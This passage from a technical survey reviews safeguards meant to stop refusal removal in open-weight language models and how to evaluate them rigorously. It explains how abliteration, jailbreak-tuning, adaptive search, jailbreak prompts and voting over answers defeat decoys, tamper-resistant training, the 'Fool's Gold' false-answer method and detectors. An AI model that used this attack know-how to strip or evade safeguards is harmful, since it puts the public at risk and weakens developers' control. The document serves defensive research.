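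Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could add decoys to models before redistributing them. This would protect people who download only that copy, but an attacker could usually get the original elsewhere. The method therefore makes the most sense for a developer who adds decoys before the first release and never publishes the earlier version. Even then, the decoys mainly obstruct people who rely on automatic tools.

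### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training addresses harmful fine-tuning, the attack that the decoy tests left out. The developer typically simulates this attack during training and adjusts the model so that the fine-tuning has less effect. One such method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a model of little use.

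These methods have held up poorly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies in which attackers undid the protection within several hundred training steps (updates to the weights) or fewer. The paper leaves TAR, a well-known method, out of its comparison because TAR needs a lot of compute and is difficult to tune. Earlier tests had also found that TAR made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

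*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks and found current defences largely unsuccessful. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with requests that contain a jailbreak. Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on resistance. The base and chat versions of a model sometimes differed, but in opposite directions in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. A developer therefore has to measure tamper resistance on the finished model.

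A defence that survives 100 training steps may fail after 1,000, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why protection erodes as training continues. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) reviews this research and concludes that attackers who adapt their fine-tuning and preserve the model's abilities can defeat tamper-resistant defences in general.

Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences against fine-tuning assume the attacker has to teach the model something harmful. A pretrained model already has a great deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker can jailbreak it instead. On three benchmarks, simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

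Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which adds simulated abliteration to the training. According to Russinovich, variants of ablation still got past this defence 49% to 68% of the time in the method's own evaluation. Defences against fine-tuning, and defences against ablation such as the decoys, therefore need testing against both attacks.

### Making the answers unreliable once refusal is gone

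Russinovich's method, Fool's Gold, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. It trains a model to behave normally when released, but to give fluent, confident and wrong answers to hazardous requests after abliteration. This is meant to make the model untrustworthy, because if half of its instructions fail and nothing marks which half, an attacker has to spend time and materials finding out.

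The developer first abliterates a private copy of the model and collects its answers to chemical and biological requests that the original refuses. The abliterated copy then rewrites each answer so that one critical element is wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of steps, while the rest stays the same. Training alternates between two conditions:

1. With abliteration simulated, the model learns to produce the false answers. The developer re-estimates the refusal direction every 100 steps.
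2. Without abliteration, the model learns to keep refusing hazardous requests and to answer harmless ones as the original did.

Next, the developer abliterates the new model, samples several answers to each request and uses a judge model to check them. The developer then trains the model further to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones.

A harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that a model can learn behaviour that depends on whether it has been attacked. Russinovich trained the model to open its replies with a fixed marker. When training included simulated abliteration, the probability of the marker rose from 0.55% in the released model to 99.98% after a real attack. Without simulated abliteration in training, it fell from 78.3% to 0.14%.

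Russinovich tested the full method on eight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, and seven met the success criteria set in advance. After abliteration, 51–90% of these models' answers to new hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for abliterated models without the defence.

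However, attackers can sample many answers and take the most common value for each element. This works if the correct value recurs while the errors vary, but fails if the model repeats the same error. The table shows the percentage of answers with fatal flaws for three models, and how often combining the most common values from 64 answers recovered a complete, correct procedure.

| Model after abliteration | Flawed, no defence | Flawed, with Fool's Gold | Recovered by voting |
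|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 90 | 2 of 24 requests |
| Gemma-4 31B | 2 | 86 | 6 of 24 requests |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13 | 51 | 15 of 24 requests |

For Qwen3.5 27B, the defence therefore spoils individual answers without preventing a patient attacker from getting correct ones.

The rates also depend on the judge model, GPT-4.1. An expert who did not know its verdicts found fatal flaws in 86% of the answers it had marked as fatally flawed, but also in about 40% of those it had passed. The judge had missed more errors in the undefended models' answers, which made the defence look more effective than it was. Correcting for the expert's judgements roughly halves the measured gain but leaves it positive.

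Further training weakened the defence if the attacker had useful information. On Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning on 100 unverified answers from another company's abliterated model cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The share of critical elements that the model stated correctly rose from 16% to 38%, the same as for an undefended copy given the same fine-tuning, so by that measure the defence no longer had any effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only compliance was much less effective because the reward did not depend on whether the answers were correct. It left 53–63% of answers fatally flawed.

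The more basic gap is that Fool's Gold responds only to attacks on the weights. Jailbreak prompts cut the defended Qwen3-14B's refusal rate to 1.7% without any edit to the weights, and only 19% of the answers were then fatally flawed, about the same as for the original model. Someone who has downloaded the model can therefore avoid the false answers by using a jailbreak instead of editing the weights, so the method can't replace protection against prompts. Russinovich deliberately limited the defence to attacks on the weights, because false answers in the unedited model would change how it behaves for ordinary users.

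### Who the false answers could mislead

A procedure that doesn't work can still be dangerous, because a wrong quantity or temperature could injure the person following it or somebody nearby. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models were potentially more hazardous than the correct procedure, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

Security researchers who use edited models would get confident falsehoods without warning, and so would people who don't realise their model has been abliterated. The errors also spread beyond the chemical and biological requests used in training. When other kinds of harmful request asked for a procedure, 84% of the attacked Qwen3-14B's answers were flawed, compared with 21% without the defence.

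The released models changed slightly too. All eight refused or evaded harmless requests more often, by up to 9 percentage points. Even without an attack, GPT-OSS-20B became about 5 points more likely to give a specific wrong value in a test of ordinary laboratory protocols. Standard tests of knowledge and maths showed almost no loss, so a developer relying on them would have missed these changes.

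Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and says a release would need a notice warning people about edited versions. The notice would help legitimate users, but attackers who read it would also know to check the answers or choose another model. Like the decoys, the method works only if the original weights stay private. It also does little if a comparable model without the defence is available, so Russinovich proposes it for the first release at a new level of capability.

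### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested a safeguard that does not depend on refusal. They removed text related to biological threats before training, so that the model would not learn information it could later give out. They made a list of technical terms and searched every document for them. In the strictest version, they discarded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and put many of them back. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

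Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related text. That is more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood, including Circuit Breakers, alone and combined with LAT. Fine-tuning can quickly restore an ability that safety training has only suppressed, but the filtered models had to learn the material almost from the beginning.

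Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train the models, so a well-funded attacker could afford to use more. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A larger model might infer some of the missing information from general biology, which would make filtering less effective.

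The main weakness is that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Circuit Breakers helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieved documents.

### What an attacker has to do to defeat each defence

| Safeguard | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | One ablation, or a few minutes of fine-tuning |
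| Decoy directions | Several rounds of re-estimation, or a copy of the original model; fine-tuning is untested |
| Tamper-resistant training | Longer or better adapted fine-tuning, or an attack that needs none |
| Fool's Gold | A jailbreak prompt, correct information from another source, or, on some models, a vote over many answers |
| Filtered training data | Documents that supply the missing knowledge, or possibly fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens |

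An attacker needs only the model and some computing time to defeat ordinary refusals, decoys and tamper-resistant training, and does not have to know anything about the subject of the request. But filtering the training data forces the attacker to find the missing information elsewhere. Someone who can do that needs the model less, although it could still help them understand and apply what they find.

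Timing also limits the choice. A developer has to filter the data before training, so filtering can't help a model that already exists. Decoys and Fool's Gold can be added to a finished model, but only before it is published. Russinovich suggests that Fool's Gold could work alongside either decoys or filtering, but nobody has shown how well either combination performs.

Filtering also works only for harms that depend on specialist knowledge. Writing a convincing scam message takes little more than ordinary skill with language, and removing that skill would make the model useless. For such harms, refusal is the main protection a developer can build into the weights, and people can remove it in minutes. The developer should therefore assume that the model will comply when deciding whether to publish it.

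## Running an evaluation whose result can be trusted

Several of the defences covered so far did well in early tests and badly in harder ones. JBShield failed against the attack designed for it in *Revisiting JBShield*, and decoy directions failed after researchers estimated the refusal direction again. A developer needs to find such failures before relying on a defence. For one tied to the refusal feature, an evaluator can work in this order:

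1. State the attacker's access and budget.
2. List every component that relies on the refusal feature.
3. Disable the feature and see what still refuses.
4. Design a new attack against the complete defended system.
5. Measure harmful answers, ability and over-refusal together.
6. Report how uncertain the results are.

### Stating the attacker's access and budget

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when researchers can meaningfully compare two attack success rates. They start from a threat model, which states what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what resources and information the attacker has. Comparing an attack that gets one try at each request with an attack that gets hundreds is a mistake, much like comparing the two-year survival rate for a new medical treatment with the three-year rate for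 an old one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its finished text and the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and attackers who see only the finished text. For a refusal defence, the evaluator should also state whether the attacker can edit the weights, write the start of the reply or see a detector's verdicts, since each has changed the outcome of earlier tests.

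The number of tries matters because an attack that rarely works on a single try can often succeed over many. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of tries on average. If every try at every request has an independent 2% chance, 50 tries will succeed at least once on 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of requests. But if the attack always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, 50 tries will still succeed on only 2%. The single-try average is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to test repeated attempts directly.

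If an evaluator reports a success rate without the number of tries that produced it, readers can't tell whether the rate applies to the attackers they expect.

### Listing what relies on the feature

The list should include the model's own refusals, any steering that strengthens refusal, and any probe that reads the model's activations, even one that was not trained on refusals.

One way to check whether a probe depends on the refusal feature is to measure the cosine similarity between its weights and the refusal direction. A more direct check is to ablate the refusal feature, run the same harmful prompts again and see whether the probe's score falls. This also works for detectors that have no single direction to compare, and it can reveal a detector that reads a different signal computed from the refusal feature in an earlier layer.

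An evaluator who skips the list may miss safeguards that fail together. A sign of this is a report that gives a separate failure rate for each of two safeguards, or multiplies the rates, without counting the attacks that got past both.

### Disabling the feature before trying prompts

Ablation takes little time and shows what the model does when the feature is completely suppressed. This is a realistic attack on a model with published weights. For a hosted model, it shows how much protection would remain if a prompt suppressed the feature just as thoroughly. If the model still refuses after ablation, the evaluator should re-estimate the refusal direction before concluding that the model has a second way to refuse.

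The evaluator also needs to know that the attack worked as intended. Russinovich required each edited model to pass an acceptance test before evaluating the defence. To pass, the model could refuse at most 20% of a reserved set of harmful prompts and produce degenerate text at most 25% of the time. A judge also had to confirm that the model was really complying, and models with an optional reasoning mode had to pass with the mode on and off. When an attack failed the test, Russinovich looked for a stronger one and did not count the failure in the defence's favour.

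That rule suits Fool's Gold, which assumes that the attacker can remove refusal. An attack might never succeed against a defence meant to preserve refusal, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how long to search. Running the same search on the undefended model is a useful control. If the search fails there too, the attack is too weak to test the defence.

Without this step, all the evidence comes from prompts. A low attack success rate could then mean that something else in the model causes refusals, or only that those prompts did not suppress the feature enough.

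### Why known attacks overstate robustness

A fixed set of attacks contains prompts that people found by attacking earlier models. A developer can train on these prompts, adjust a threshold until the defence blocks them, or choose a design that happens to stop them. Blocking them doesn't show how the defence would perform against someone who studies it and looks for a new weakness.

Researchers in image recognition learned over several years that a defence has to be tested with attacks designed specifically against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires such an adaptive attack to be built after the defence is complete and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the evaluator has to design the attack again for the new version. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to the test data that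 researchers hold back while building a model. A developer who keeps adjusting the defence until it stops one particular attack can no longer use that attack as a fair test.

By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with adaptive tests, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 defences they tested, which came from leading conferences. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that defeated an earlier one, but hadn't adapted the attack to the new defence. Other tests searched for attacks using a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search might have missed an attack that worked.

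Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' developers had tried. They recommend attacking the whole system, finding the one or two parts it really depends on, and adding complexity only when a simple attack fails. They also conclude that nobody can fully automate this work, because each defence needs its own analysis. For a defence built on the refusal feature, the evaluator should start with that feature and any rule that turns measurements of it into a decision.

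Attackers can also try several methods on the same request. Suppose one attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests and another succeeds on 30 of the others. Their average success rate is 25%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 50 requests. The evaluator should therefore count a request as broken if any attack worked on it.

### The test of twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* applied these lessons to language models. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on attacks, some used a separate filter, and some relied on information hidden from the attacker.

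For each defence, the researchers used the attacks they thought most likely to work, chosen from four kinds. One used gradients, one trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and one had a language model repeatedly improve earlier attempts. The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences for $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

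Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which also failed under re-estimation, let through 100% of attacks on HarmBench requests.

The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The "Tasks completed", "Known attack" and "Adaptive search" columns are percentages. The last column gives the median number of queries before the search first succeeded, excluding cases where it failed within 800 queries.

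| Model and defence | Tasks completed | Known attack | Adaptive search | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74.2 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 57.7 | 0 | 89 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39.2 | 0 | 71 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 72.2 | 0 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 66.0 | 0 | 71 | 110 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 76.3 | 0 | 47 | 73.5 |

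The known attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so it cannot show whether a defence helps that model. Adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time. If an evaluator uses only the known attack, three defences look perfect on GPT-5 Mini or Gemini: MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions; PIGuard, which is a filter; and Spotlighting, which marks which text the model should trust.

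People did even better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the participants, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Most of the 12 defences were designed to stop planted instructions, and only two were tested here against ordinary jailbreaks on HarmBench. None was built on an estimated refusal direction, so these success rates don't predict how a refusal defence would perform. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their adaptive attack got past a detector based on a refusal vector at least 96% of the time. An evaluation that left out adaptive attacks is usually easy to recognise, because every attack it lists is older than the defence and it describes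 no attempt to exploit the defence's design.

### When the attacker has limited tries

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how much effort that takes. A company with a hosted model could object that its users don't have unlimited tries, because it can limit requests and ban accounts that send suspicious ones.

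*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) excluded proprietary models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which made large tests impractical. An attacker may be more willing than a researcher to open new accounts, but each one still takes time or money.

The objection is weaker when an attack needs few queries. Across the AgentDojo results, the median number of queries in a successful search ranged from 13 to 110. A service that recognised every suspicious request and banned an account after 20 would stop more than half of the searches that eventually beat PIGuard on Gemini. Without a defence, more than half of the successful searches would finish before the ban. A defence that can be beaten may therefore still be useful if it gives the operator time to notice the attack.

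Limits on requests also hinder finding an attack more than using it. Someone can develop a prompt on an open model, or spread the search over many accounts, and then share a version that works on the first try. An evaluation should therefore report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to use it.

The evaluator can report attack success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, along with the attacker's access, the computing time and the number of tries that triggered an alarm. An operator can look up the success rate that matches its own limits. A developer who plans to publish the weights should use the highest success rate that any attack reached, since nobody can ban people who run the model on their own hardware.

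### Measuring harm, ability and over-refusal together

All three measurements should come from the same version of the system with the same thresholds. Otherwise, a developer could report attack success from a strict setting and over-refusal from a lenient one, a combination no user would ever get.

PIGuard resisted the adaptive search better than the other defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the system completed only 39.2% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74.2%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like PIGuard would keep their advantage at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

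It helps to set the limits a defended model must meet before seeing the results. Russinovich required the model to refuse at least 85% of hazardous requests before any attack and to lose no more than two percentage points on school maths problems. Russinovich also limited how much less helpful it could become on harmless requests. Without these measurements, an evaluation may report a very low attack success rate for a system that refuses too much or can no longer do its job.

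False alarms from a detector need special care because attacks are rare in real traffic. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. A service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. If the detector blocks prompts automatically, roughly 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If people review the alarms, they have to read about 100 harmless prompts for every attack they find.

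A balanced test hides this problem. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. On such a set, the same detector would raise 495 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. In the million prompts, about half of the alarms would be false even if the false-alarm rate were 0.01%. The evaluator should therefore measure false alarms on a large sample of ordinary traffic and calculate the expected number per day.

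### Checking the judge

The measured harm also depends on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judge models with human labels on the same 596 replies. Each human label was the majority vote of three people on whether the reply was harmful.

Precision is the share of replies flagged by the judge that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. Together with the true rate, they determine what the judge will report:

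reported success rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

The table gives percentages. The last column applies this formula to Gao's results.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45 |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 |

The replies are the same in every row, but the reported success rate ranges from 3% to 53%. A developer who switched from the HarmBench classifier to Qwen2.5 7B could appear to have cut attack success by more than four-fifths without changing the model being tested.

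Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. The correction doesn't help with Qwen2.5 7B, which mainly errs by missing harmful replies. These judges were small open models with a prompt that Gao had not tuned, so stronger judges may do much better. The 596 replies also came from a set made for validating the HarmBench classifier, which may have favoured that classifier.

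A judge's accuracy on one set of replies may not carry over to another. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for replies that four open models gave under several attacks. On a balanced selection of these replies, the judges were right slightly more than half the time on average. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1 8B's replies to plain requests.

The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges are no better than chance in general. But the flagged replies determine an attack success rate, because an evaluator who relied on that judge would have counted them all as successes.

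Judge errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless replies, an attack that tries 10,000 variations of a request will produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, this kind of attack had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

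Adding more judges may not solve the problem either. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong. The evaluator therefore needs human labels for a sample of replies from the model, defence and attack being tested. The sample should include replies that the judge marked harmless, since otherwise the evaluator can't find harm the judge missed.

Human labels can change a conclusion. One of Russinovich's tests required the undefended model to give a correct procedure for at least half of the requests, so that a lower rate from the defended model would be meaningful. Qwen3.5 122B met this requirement according to an automated judge. But when people scored two sets of its answers without knowing the judge's verdicts, the rates were only 29.2% and 37.5%, so Russinovich treated that part of the results as exploratory.

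### Reporting uncertainty

An attack that never succeeds in a test can still succeed later. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an attack succeeds in 0 of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1%. Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

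When an attack succeeds on some requests, the Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, gives a range of plausible success rates. The strongest attack on RTV, the detector proposed in *Revisiting JBShield*, succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. The 95% interval is about 3% to 14%, so a defence with a measured rate of 10% in a similar test would not clearly be worse.

Repeating a request usually provides less information than trying the same number of different requests. Suppose 100 attempts consist of 10 tries at each of 10 requests, and all the tries at a given request have the same outcome. The test then contains only 10 independent results, and zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Russinovich accounts for this by resampling whole prompts, together with all their answers, when calculating confidence intervals.

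If a report gives no confidence intervals, readers can mistake small differences for progress. A sign of this is a report that ranks defences whose results differ by two or three successful attacks in 100 attempts.

These intervals cover only the variation expected from repeating the same kind of test. They do not allow for errors by the judge or for untried attacks, which an adaptive attacker will look for. The evaluator should therefore describe the attacks that failed as well as those that worked, and say how much effort went into each, so that the next person can start from there.
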